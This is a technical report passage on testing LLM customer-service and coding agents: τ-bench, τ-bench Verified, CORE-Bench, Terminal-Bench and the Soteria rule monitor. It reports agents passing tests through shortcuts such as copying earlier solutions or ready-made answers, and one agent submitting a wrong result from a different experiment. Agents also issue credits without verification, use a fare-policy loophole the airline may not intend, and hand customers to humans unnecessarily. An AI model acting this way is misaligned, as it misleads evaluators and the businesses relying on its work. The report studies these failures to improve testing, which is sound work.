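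Judge errors change the pass rates in the previous table. The simplest method that Wang and colleagues tested, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, recognised 95.1% of successful runs. Its other published figures imply that it also passed about 14% of failed ones. If a booking assistant truly succeeds 90% of the time, such a judge would pass about 0.90 × 0.951 + 0.10 × 0.14, or 87%, of its runs. The chance of reaching 18 passes in 20 then falls from 68% to about 51%, although the assistant is no worse. A team that knows the judge's error rates can estimate the true success rate p from the observed pass rate q:

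p = (q − f) / (r − f)

In this formula, r is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and f is the share of failed runs that it passes. Epidemiologists have used an equivalent correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978.

The correction does not help if the judge's verdicts have no effect. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Like a booking assistant, the agent must get the customer's confirmation before it acts. In one batch of 100 simulated conversations, the automatic check reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. From the observed pass rate of 100%, the formula estimates a true success rate of at least 100%, which is wrong given those defects.

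The judge had detected many of the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a later set of 220 conversations. But its only scoring categories were the customer's intention, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, and none of these covered mistakes in the shopping cart or mishandled confirmations. It filed 113 of its 114 notes about such mistakes under tone of voice. The final pass-or-fail decision depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, not on the judge's scores. The low detection rate is therefore due more to the test's design than to the model's ability to detect errors.

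Zhang and colleagues studied a single product and deliberately included many difficult conversations, so their rates may not apply elsewhere. Their human reviewers missed defects too. Two people independently read 80 conversations and agreed in 72 cases (90%) on whether there was a defect. Because most conversations had no defect, chance would have produced about 74% agreement, so kappa was only 0.61. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had found a real defect that the other had missed. Calibrating a judge against one person's labels can therefore count some of its correct verdicts as errors and some of its errors as correct.

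### Automating the step definitions

BDD has always required someone to write and maintain the code behind the sentences. Alcântara Júnior and colleagues built BrinAI, a group of LLM agents that does part of this work. BrinAI reads a scenario and the project's code, plans and writes the step definitions, runs the scenario in an isolated environment, and uses any error messages to repair the code. It got 77 of 171 scenarios from open-source projects to run successfully (45.0%). The best baseline, a language model that wrote the code in a single attempt, got 22 to run (12.9%). BrinAI cost about 10 cents per scenario, compared with half a cent for the baseline.

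This result concerns ordinary software, not agent systems, so it does not show that BrinAI could write step definitions for a booking assistant, which would also need a simulated guest, a judge and a pass rate. A scenario that runs successfully may still check very little, as with the empty step definitions mentioned earlier. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* therefore proposes a stricter measure, which counts a generated test only if it passes on the correct program and catches the deliberate errors that a reference test catches.

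Language models can also write the scenarios, with some loss of control. *Private GPTs for LLM-driven testing in software development and machine learning* (2025) reports small trials in which models wrote better test code when plain-language requirements were first turned into Gherkin. Gherkin written by hand gave the best results. In one case the model added test inputs that nobody had asked for. Such an addition may be a useful idea or a mistaken requirement, and the purpose of the conversation with the domain expert is to decide which.

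### The missing comparison

No published controlled experiment appears to have tested whether Given-When-Then scenarios improve the testing of LLM agents. In the closest work, *Evaluating Compound AI Systems through Behaviors, Not Benchmarks*, Bhagat, Shastry and colleagues (2025) tested question-answering assistants for celebrity trivia, sports and an airline. A language model wrote 300 scenarios for each assistant, and an algorithm selected 30 that differed from one another and covered many of the available documents. The researchers removed scenarios that the documents could not support, which usually left 10 to 15, and turned each remaining one into ten conversations of seven questions.

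The assistants failed about twice as often on these questions as on existing datasets that people had written from the same sources. This suggests that the procedure finds weaknesses that the older datasets miss, but it does not show how much the scenarios contributed. Many of the new questions required information from several documents or referred back to earlier answers, which would make them harder in any format. Bhagat and colleagues also did not test whether developers who use scenarios build better assistants.

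A controlled experiment could give several teams the same agent with the same hidden faults. Half the teams would receive the requirements as scenarios and half as ordinary prose, with equal time and an equal budget for test runs. The researchers would count the faults each team found and the false alarms it raised. Until someone runs this experiment, the case for scenarios rests on their long use in ordinary software and on a hotel manager's ability to read one and object to it.

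## τ-bench: checking the final state of a customer-service task over repeated runs

τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, checks results with ordinary code instead of a model judge. A model judge can be wrong, so a team that relies on one has to keep comparing it with people. τ-bench avoids this by using only tasks with a single correct outcome, which code can look for in a database. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released the benchmark in June 2024. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes its two sets of tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

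### The four parts of a task

In each task, the agent's instructions include a policy document. The airline's policy is several pages long. For example, it sets baggage allowances by cabin and membership tier, and it requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it.

The second part is a database with tools for reading and changing it. The airline database has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The tools enforce some of the policy and leave the rest to the agent. For example, the booking tool rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but the tool for changing flights will make changes that the policy forbids without returning an error.

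A second language model plays the customer, following instructions hidden from the agent. The instructions describe who the customer is, what they want, what they would accept instead and how they talk, and the agent has to ask for the information it needs. The simulated customer sees only the messages, not the agent's tool calls, and ends the run by sending a stop marker.

The last part is the annotated end state, which lists the database changes a correct run makes and any facts the agent must tell the customer. In the hotel scenario's terms, the database and the hidden instructions are the "Given" and the annotation is the "Then". The policy has no equivalent in that scenario because it applies to every task.

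### A ticket the airline will not change

Yao and colleagues illustrate the airline tasks with a customer named Mia Li, who has a ticket to Los Angeles and wants to fly to San Francisco on the same day instead. Her hidden instructions are to ask for a cancellation and a new booking if the airline can't change the ticket. The simulated time is 15:00 on 15 May 2024.

1. Mia asks for the change, and the agent looks up her reservation. It is a basic economy ticket, booked at 18:00 the day before.
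2. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket. (The full policy also forbids changing the destination on any ticket.)
3. The policy does allow a customer to cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, and only 21 hours have passed. A few hours later, the agent would normally have had to refuse this as well.
4. The agent explains the rule, offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one, and waits for an answer.
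5. Mia agrees to the cancellation. The agent calls the cancellation tool, and the reservation's status changes to "cancelled".
6. To finish what the instructions ask for, the agent still has to find a flight to San Francisco, get Mia's approval of the details and call the booking tool.
7. When the conversation ends, code compares the database with the annotated end state, in which the old reservation is cancelled and a new one exists.

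The run would fail if the agent called the flight-change tool instead, even though the tool would make the change and Mia would be pleased. It would also fail if the agent politely refused and left the ticket as it was.

The simulated customer can accidentally make the task harder. In the illustration, Mia accepts the offer by saying "In that case just cancel it". An agent that took this literally and never rebooked would also fail, although a human reader might not blame it.

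### The rule for success

The grade r of a run is the product of two checks, each of which is 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

Neither check gives partial credit. The first, r_action, is 1 only if the final database is identical to the annotated one. The second, r_output, is 1 only if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information.

One task from the shop uses both checks. A customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The only correct change to the database is the return of the bottle, and the agent's messages must include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Code searches the messages for these exact characters, so an agent that rounded the first figure to $54 would fail.

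The comparison covers the whole database, so it also catches changes that nobody asked for. It does not check how the agent words its replies or how often it searches, and a good "Then" line should leave the agent the same freedom.

In another task from the shop, a customer has mistyped her address and wants it corrected on all her orders. She can't remember the order numbers and mentions only a jigsaw. The agent corrected her profile and the jigsaw order, swapped the jigsaw for an easier one and asked whether she needed anything else. She said no and thanked it. The run failed the database check because a second order still had the old address, even though the conversation looked successful.

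This kind of grading is fast, but writing the tasks is slow because the annotators have to make sure that only one outcome is acceptable. If the hidden instructions don't specify a payment method, for example, the simulated customer may choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next. Yao and colleagues tried each draft with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those with very low success rates. Some mistakes remained, and the next section covers their repair.

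### Several successes in a row

A shop that handles thousands of similar requests needs an agent that gets them right every time, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task.

If one run of a task succeeds with probability p, then k independent runs all succeed with probability pᵏ. Testers don't know p, only that c of their n runs succeeded. They can estimate pass^k by imagining that they pick k of the n runs at random and asking how often every run they pick is a success:

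pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

As before, C(n, k) counts the possible groups of k runs out of n, so C(c, k) counts the groups that contain only successes. Each group has probability pᵏ of containing only successes, so the expected share of all-success groups is also pᵏ and the estimate is correct on average.

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs of a task, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, or about 36%. Cubing the observed success rate of 75% gives 42%.

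Cubing the observed rate gives too high a figure on average, which is easier to see with two runs of a task whose true success rate is 50%. The true pass^2 is 25%. The formula gives 1 if both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, so it averages 25%. Squaring the observed rate gives 1 a quarter of the time, 0.25 half the time and 0 a quarter of the time, so it averages 37.5%.

It also matters that the averaging over tasks comes last. Two agents can have the same average success rate and very different values of pass^k:

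| Agent | Average success | pass^3 | pass^8 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a quarter of its runs on every task | 75% | 42% | 10% | 98% |
| Always fails on a quarter of the tasks, never on the others | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The first agent may fail on any customer's request. The second fails on the same requests each time, so the shop can identify them and send them to its staff.

The last column shows pass@k, an older measure of the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Its estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With 6 successes in 8 runs, pass@3 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any group of three must include a success. Researchers who test code generation often use pass@k, since a programmer can generate several programs and keep one that passes the tests. But a customer-service agent usually gets one attempt, and a wrong cancellation may be hard to undo.

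Anthropic writes that by ten runs, pass@k approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0%. This is roughly true of the first agent in the table, but for the second agent both measures stay at 75%.

An agent can have a low pass^k because it is inconsistent or because it can't do the tasks, since one that fails every run is perfectly consistent and scores zero. A Princeton University page, *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, therefore reports consistency separately from accuracy. One agent has an accuracy of 32.1% and an outcome consistency of 0.69, while another has an accuracy of 80.8% and an outcome consistency of 0.65.

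### The first results

The best model in the original experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 for the shop was about 25%, compared with the 2% or so expected if it were equally likely to succeed on every task and the 61% expected if it always failed the same tasks. GPT-4o evidently completed some tasks reliably and others only in some runs.

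Yao and colleagues also removed the policy document to see how much the agents used it. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks. Most of its successes on the shop tasks apparently needed little more than common sense, so the airline tasks are the better test of following written rules.

They then read 40 failed runs from the shop. Four failed because the customer's instructions contained a mistake or were ambiguous. In more than half of the other 36, the agent gave a tool the wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it took the wrong kind of action, such as exchanging one item straight away when the customer had two to exchange and the policy allows only one exchange per order. In the rest, it completed only part of the request.

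### How reliable is a simulated customer?

Yao and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the agent and to one for the simulated customer, so that the same request would lead to varied conversations. As in the hotel tests, the customer's mistakes can be counted against the agent. The researchers compared four ways of running the simulated customer, including one in which a model checks each reply before the agent sees it. For each method, they read 50 failed airline runs and attributed only 2% to 4% of the failures to the customer.

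A later review in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) was less reassuring. Two annotators read each conversation and found at least one error by the simulated customer in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of shop conversations. Most errors were harmless, but 13% of airline conversations and 12% of shop ones contained an error serious enough to prevent success. GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer in these conversations. It failed about 44% of airline runs in the main experiments, so simulated customers may have caused nearly a third of its airline failures. The two reviews used different models and methods, which may explain some of the gap between their results.

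### τ²-bench: the customer also has tools

In the original tasks, only the agent can change anything. In technical support, the customer often has to do part of the work, such as restarting a phone. τ²-bench, released in June 2025, added tasks set at a telephone company, where the simulated customer has 30 tools of its own for checking and changing the settings of a simulated phone.

A customer might report that mobile data has stopped working. The agent can look up the account and enable roaming, but only the customer can see the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. The agent has to ask for these things clearly and make sense of the answers.

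The simulated phone also makes the customer model more reliable. If the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer model checks the phone instead of remembering or inventing an answer. Barres and colleagues found customer errors in 16% of these conversations, and serious errors in 6%.

A program builds the tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with code that creates it, the tool calls that fix it, and assertions that are true once it is fixed. The program combines faults and checks that the problem remains until the last fix is applied, and that every assertion then holds. This produced 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues selected 114. They graded these by the assertions alone, for example that the phone has service, and did not compare the whole database. This allows several acceptable end states, but an agent could also pass after making an unnecessary change that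 no assertion covers.

GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the telephone tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the four models, completed about 49%. To find out how much of the difficulty came from dealing with a customer, Barres and colleagues removed the customer and gave the agent all the tools and a written description of the problem. Success rates rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Both still failed many tasks, especially long ones, so dealing with the customer accounted for only part of the difficulty.

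The simulated customer's personality also affected the results. Agents generally did better with a patient office administrator than with an anxious retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing. With no personality specified, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. A team that doesn't specify a personality may therefore not be testing an easy case.

### τ³-bench: company documents and telephone calls

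Sierra released τ³-bench in March 2026. It corrects the older tasks and adds a banking domain and live voice calls. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) is a packaged version for running the 375 text tasks.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) spreads a bank's policy over 698 documents about products, procedures and tools. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. The agent starts with 14 tools and can use 51 more only after finding them in the documents, so a failed search can leave it without a tool it needs.

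The hidden instructions for the simulated customer now include conditional rules. For instance, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. These rules bring the conversation to the point the task is meant to test, and the model playing the customer improvises the rest. Reviewers found serious errors by the simulated customer in only 4 of 194 conversations. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers still lack much of the variety of real ones, including differences in expertise, local expressions and bad grammar.

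At launch, the best system, GPT-5.2 with a command line for searching the documents, completed 25.5% of the 97 banking tasks. The best pass^4 for any system was 13.4%. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents each task required, the best result was 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5. Many failures therefore came after the search. In one task, the customer claims that the bank has approved all the payment disputes and asks for the matching credits. Many agents went ahead with the credits without checking, although the system had shown a dispute as still under review.

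The voice tests use a simulated caller who may have an accent, interrupt or call from a noisy street. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) separates the simulation's clock from real time, so a slow but capable model can play the caller. In Sierra's launch announcement, *τ³-Bench*, voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. Text agents completed about 54% without extended reasoning and about 85% with it. A single misheard letter in a name or email address could stop the agent from verifying the caller, and every later step then failed. In May 2026 Barres wrote that voice agents had since closed most of the gap to text models without reasoning.

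Scores on the banking tasks have roughly doubled since the launch. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard, ranked Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, Grok 4.6 second with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 third with 50.5%. The comparison with March is approximate because the test set-ups may differ.

The original airline tasks are less useful for comparing current models, since 24 of the 50 have known faults. Princeton's older leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, has a top score of 56%, but its maintainers no longer add new models. On the 26 tasks without known faults, the best accuracy on the Princeton consistency page is 83.1%.

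### What the final database leaves out

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that passing their check may be necessary for a good run but is not sufficient. If the agent cancelled Mia's ticket before she agreed, it would break the policy but leave the same records as if it had waited. A refund paid without an identity check poses the same problem. A later section specifies a rule about the order of the agent's actions so that code can check it.

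Sometimes doing things in the wrong order changes the end state. The bank in τ³-bench automatically rejects a credit limit increase while the customer has a dispute pending. One customer asks to file a dispute and then to raise their credit limit, and many agents handled the requests in that order, so the increase was rejected. The database check catches this mistake only because the bank's rules make the order affect the end state.

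Harm that the database doesn't record is harder to catch. The shop's agent could look up a stranger's order and read out the address without changing the database. It could also promise an immediate refund when the policy says five to seven business days. The output check would miss the false promise because it only tests whether the required information is present.

An agent can also pass for the wrong reason. When the agent should refuse a request, the correct end state is often the same as the starting state, so an agent that does nothing also ends in the correct state. Similarly, when Shi and colleagues took away the bank's documents, the agents still passed about 2% of the tasks, because two of the 97 test whether an agent avoids inventing an answer when the information doesn't exist.

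Testers can cover some of these gaps by recording and checking more. τ²-bench tasks can include statements about the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue", but grading them brings back the problem of judging free text. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft benchmark that grades side effects as well as the final records and tests whether an agent can succeed twenty times in a row. An agent that succeeds in 95% of runs on a task has only about a 36% chance of doing that.

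## τ-bench and CORE-Bench repaired: failures caused by the test

Every τ-bench score depends on the annotated end states being right. Some were wrong, so an agent could follow the airline's policy exactly and still be marked as failing. A tester should therefore check that the system really failed before looking for the component that caused the failure.

### Auditing τ-bench

Many of the repairs began with Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon, who were studying which of an agent's actions lead to failure. In *SABER*, they found that mistakes in the benchmark limited any agent to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. They reviewed every task by hand and released a corrected version, τ-bench Verified.

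In one corrected task, a customer named Ethan Martin complains about a delayed flight. The policy lets the agent issue a compensation certificate for a delay only after changing or cancelling the reservation, and Ethan wants neither. The agent should therefore look up his details, confirm the facts and leave the database unchanged. But the original annotation listed a $150 certificate among the expected actions, so an agent that followed the policy failed, while one that broke it by issuing the certificate could pass. Cuadron and colleagues removed the certificate from the annotation.

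A shop task had a simpler error. The customer wanted to exchange an item for the cheapest version, and the annotated answer was to exchange the item for itself, although the policy requires the replacement to be a different option of the same product.

In other tasks the customer's instructions were too vague. Cuadron and colleagues found this problem in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, and the grader would accept only one. A few requests were impossible for any agent to carry out. The Princeton page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* mentions tasks with dates that had already passed.

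Cuadron and colleagues list corrections to the expected actions in 24 airline tasks and 18 shop tasks, but not all of the original mistakes affected scores. Some corrections only remove an unnecessary calculation or allow two cancellations in either order, and neither changes the final database. The 70% limit implies that agents failed about 15 of the 50 airline tasks despite doing nothing wrong.

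| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |

These are averages over three runs. GPT-5 came last of the three models on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones. The original gap between first and last place was six percentage points, or three tasks out of 50, far fewer than the number of faulty tasks. Anyone who chose a model from those scores was choosing largely on noise. Part of the rise in scores may have come from details that the repair added to the customers' instructions, which could have made some tasks easier as well as fairer.

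Princeton's researchers dropped the faulty airline tasks, which avoids introducing new mistakes but makes the score less precise. Sierra repaired its tasks instead. Barres and colleagues count more than 75 fixes in τ³-bench, and in their launch announcement they credit the Amazon audit and other contributors, including Anthropic.

### The loophole in the airline's policy

The τ²-bench airline task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed by finding a loophole is harder to judge. Like Mia Li, the customer wants to change the flights on a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the annotated outcome is a refusal. But the policy also lets customers pay to move to a higher cabin, and the ban does not apply to the upgraded ticket. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Opus 4.5 found that it could upgrade the cabin first and then change the flights. Anthropic considers this the better solution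 for the customer.

The grader was probably wrong, because each step follows a written rule and the airline receives the higher fare. In two other airline tasks, both corrected by Cuadron and colleagues, the accepted solutions also upgrade a basic economy ticket to economy as part of changing it. The annotator who expected a refusal had probably overlooked this option.

The agent works for the airline, so a satisfied customer is not enough to show that it acted correctly. The airline may have wanted the ban to last for the life of the ticket, so that customers who want flexibility pay for it at the start. A human employee who noticed the gap might have asked a manager before using it. But if the airline wanted a permanent ban, it should have stated that in the policy, because the agent had only the written policy to follow.

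Under that policy, the grader was wrong to fail the agent. Marking the run as a pass would not fully repair the test, because the airline still has to decide whether it wants customers to do this. If it does, the annotation should accept the changed booking; otherwise, the policy needs another sentence to forbid it.

### CORE-Bench: a new harness and new grading

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. In its hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent receives a paper's code and data, installs the necessary software, runs the code and answers questions about the results. This version originally had 45 tasks.

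Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench and later 95%. Anthropic attributes the rise to bug fixes and a less constrained harness. Kapoor (2025) reports the effects of the harness and the grading separately in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Switching from CORE-Agent, the Princeton team's own harness, to Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score by 36 points to 78% under the old grading. Correcting the grading then added 17 points.

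The main grading fault came from a reasonable attempt to allow for variation. The benchmark's developers had run each task three times and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. For three results with standard deviation s, the usual formula gives a range of about 5s on either side of their average. When all three runs gave the same number, s was zero, so the grader rejected answers that differed even slightly. In Anthropic's example, the expected answer was 96.124991… and the grader rejected 96.12. Other questions had more than one valid interpretation. The Princeton team checked eight of Opus 4.5's rejected answers by hand and accepted them. They also removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online.

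The effect of the harness varied greatly between models, even with the old grading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Kapoor does not know which explanation is right.

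Separating the effects of the two changes would also require Opus 4.5's score with the old harness and the corrected tests. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a revised benchmark, which keeps 29 of the original tasks, some of them edited, and adds ten new ones. On these 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with CORE-Agent, the old harness, and 89.7% with Claude Code, a difference of three tasks. The old harness did almost as well once the tests were corrected, so the 36 points credited to the new harness may partly reflect an interaction with the faulty tests. The comparison is rough because the task sets differ and the model used extended reasoning only with Claude Code.

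The harness still made a large difference to other models' scores. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% on the revised benchmark with OpenAI's Codex harness and 51.3% with CORE-Agent. In one of its failed runs with CORE-Agent, the links to the paper's data led to a directory that did not exist, so the input folder was empty. The agent searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. With the same harness, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the links led to another run's directory, repaired them and passed. The broken links were a fault in the test set-up, but submitting the wrong number was the agent's mistake.

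Most of the grading errors went unnoticed while agents were weak, because few agents got far enough to give a valid answer in an unexpected form. The best score was around 20% when the team built CORE-Bench. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows a hand-checked score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, so the 95% needs care when compared with the other systems' automatic scores, some of which might also rise after a review.

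### Requirements missing from the instructions

Some tests fail an agent for doing what it was told. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete by the time a skilled person would need for them. Anthropic reports that several of METR's tasks asked agents to improve a result until it reached a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Models such as Claude failed if they stopped at the stated target, while a model that ignored the target and kept going could pass.

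Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks such as building software from source code, had a similar problem. Anthropic describes a kind of task in which the agent must write a script but isn't told where to save it. The tests check only one path, so a working script saved anywhere else fails.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28. Some came from vague or contradictory instructions, and others from outside software that had changed since release. After the repairs, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). The faulty airline tasks in τ-bench seem to have favoured some agents over others. Faulty tasks don't always have that effect, but they can still waste money. On the repaired tasks, 28.8% of the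 tokens used in failed runs had gone on work that the corrected tests showed to be solvable.

### Faulty tests that pass bad work

A faulty test can also make an agent look better than it is. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, for example, Claude read the version history, and an agent that finds an earlier run's solution there can pass without solving the problem.

Leftovers from earlier runs can also lower scores, for example when old files or a shortage of memory make several runs fail for the same reason. In either case the runs are no longer independent. Twenty successes, for instance, are much weaker evidence of reliability if nineteen of the runs copied the first. The formulas for pass^k and for the hotel's required pass rate assume independent runs, so they don't hold here.

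Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks in CORE-Bench Hard that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer in a document supplied with the paper's code. An agent could give the right number without reproducing anything. Kapoor also mentions that τ-bench once counted empty responses as successes.

These errors are easier to miss because developers have much more reason to investigate a failure than to question a pass. If they review only the failed runs, their corrections can only raise the score.

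### Checking a test before blaming the agent

Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known good result that passes every grader. This proves that the task is possible and that the graders accept at least one correct answer, but they may still reject others. Someone also has to check the solution against the policy, because a solution can match the annotated end state and still break the policy, as Ethan Martin's certificate did.

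Requiring that two experts independently reach the same verdict helps catch vague tasks. Anthropic adds that the experts should be able to pass the task themselves. For example, an expert who tries to write the Terminal-Bench script from the instructions alone will soon notice that they don't say where to save it.

Each run should start from a fresh copy of the environment, without files, history or saved data from earlier runs. The copy has to be complete, since missing data can cause failures too, as the broken links in CORE-Agent did.

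Anthropic writes that when the strongest models have a 0% pass rate on a task over many runs, the task is usually broken. Many runs are needed because an agent with a 5% chance of success on each independent run has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, but only a 0.6% chance of failing 100 times. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that no task remained unsolved after the benchmark was repaired, which supports Anthropic's claim. Running an agent that does nothing is also useful, because if it passes a task that requires work, the grader is faulty.

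None of these checks replaces reading traces. Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to search traces for specific problems, then reviewed every failed or flagged task themselves. They looked for correct answers that the grader had rejected in failed runs, and for wrong methods or calculations in successful ones. For every task, they also checked whether the agent could have found the answer ready-made. Their first review of a second set of tasks, drawn from other scientific fields, still missed some faults. It left 24 tasks, but traces from 12 further agent configurations led them to remove five of them and regrade another.

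Each repair also makes old and new scores harder to compare. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions like software, and a change in the first number means developers must rerun their agents before comparing scores.

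## A reservation-cancellation rule: specifying the order of an agent's actions

The repaired version of τ-bench still scores the airline's agent mainly by the final state of the database, which is the same whether or not the agent looked at a booking before cancelling it. To check that it looked first, a tester needs a rule about the trace. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) expresses such rules as logical formulas. One of its examples requires the agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it.

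### The rule and three traces

Here a trace is the ordered list of tool calls in a run, each with its arguments and result. It leaves out the messages between the agent and the customer. With shortened tool names, the rule is:

∀c₁:(Cancel, (x, reason), r). ∃c₂:(Lookup, x′, r′). c₂ ≺ c₁ ∧ x = x′

| Symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∀c₁:(Cancel, (x, reason), r) | For every cancellation call c₁, with reservation number x, a reason and a result r, |
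| ∃c₂:(Lookup, x′, r′) | there is a lookup call c₂, with reservation number x′ and result r′, |
| c₂ ≺ c₁ | which came before the cancellation, |
| ∧ x = x′ | and both calls concern the same reservation. |

Three short traces show how to check it by hand:

1. The agent looks up RES123, then cancels RES123. There is one cancellation to check. An earlier lookup exists and the numbers match, so the rule holds.
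2. The agent looks up RES456, then cancels RES123. The only lookup has the wrong number, so the run breaks the rule.
3. The agent looks up RES123 and refuses to cancel it. The trace contains no cancellation to check, so the rule holds trivially.

An agent that does nothing also satisfies the rule, so the rule cannot replace a check of the result. He and colleagues count a run as successful only if it reaches the intended end state and breaks no rule.

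The formula places no condition on the lookup's result, r′. An agent could therefore read that a ticket does not qualify for cancellation, cancel it anyway, and still satisfy the formula. A stricter formula requires an earlier call to a tool that checks whether the customer has already flown any part of the trip, and the result must show that they have not.

### Checking single calls, recorded runs and live runs

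Some conditions apply to a single tool call. A precondition must hold before the tool runs, and a postcondition must hold afterwards. For example, a payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method before it runs, and might have to return a confirmation number afterwards. If the cancellation tool runs but the reservation's status is not "cancelled", Soteria stops the run because the tool does not work as its contract describes.

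To grade a recorded run against the lookup rule, a program searches the calls before each cancellation for a matching lookup. In a live run, a monitor does the same search before the tool runs. It provisionally adds the proposed call to the trace and blocks the call if the longer trace would break a rule.

In one example, the agent looks up reservation RES123 and tries to cancel it without checking whether the customer has flown any of the flights. The monitor blocks the cancellation and returns a message identifying the missing check. The agent then runs the check, finds that the customer has not flown, and cancels the reservation.

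Blocking does not work for every rule. If an agent must read a file back after writing it, it can still comply at any point before the run ends, so the monitor cannot detect a violation until then.

### Soteria's evaluation

Soteria also makes the model write its plan as a small program before calling any tools. An automated verifier checks that every path through the program obeys the rules. If the check fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. The monitor still checks each call, because the agent may depart from the plan.

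He and colleagues tested this on 207 tasks: the 50 airline and 114 shop tasks in τ²-bench, and 43 tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark involving files, documents and computer commands. A language model drafted most of the 98 formulas and the researchers checked them, which took a few hours per benchmark. Four models attempted each task once with Soteria and once with each of four baselines: no safeguard, a second model that judged each call, and two rule-based monitors. The table shows the share of tasks completed without a violation.

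| Model | Airline, best baseline | Airline, Soteria | Shop, best baseline | Shop, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% |

Soteria's runs contained no violations, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the monitor blocks calls using the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations. They also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. With planning but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still broke the airline rules 12 times.

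The gains in completed tasks are more informative. Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of the shop tasks without a safeguard, even ignoring violations, compared with 90.4% with Soteria. Without Soteria, the model often gathered all the necessary information and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the change. A plan that named the next action largely solved this.

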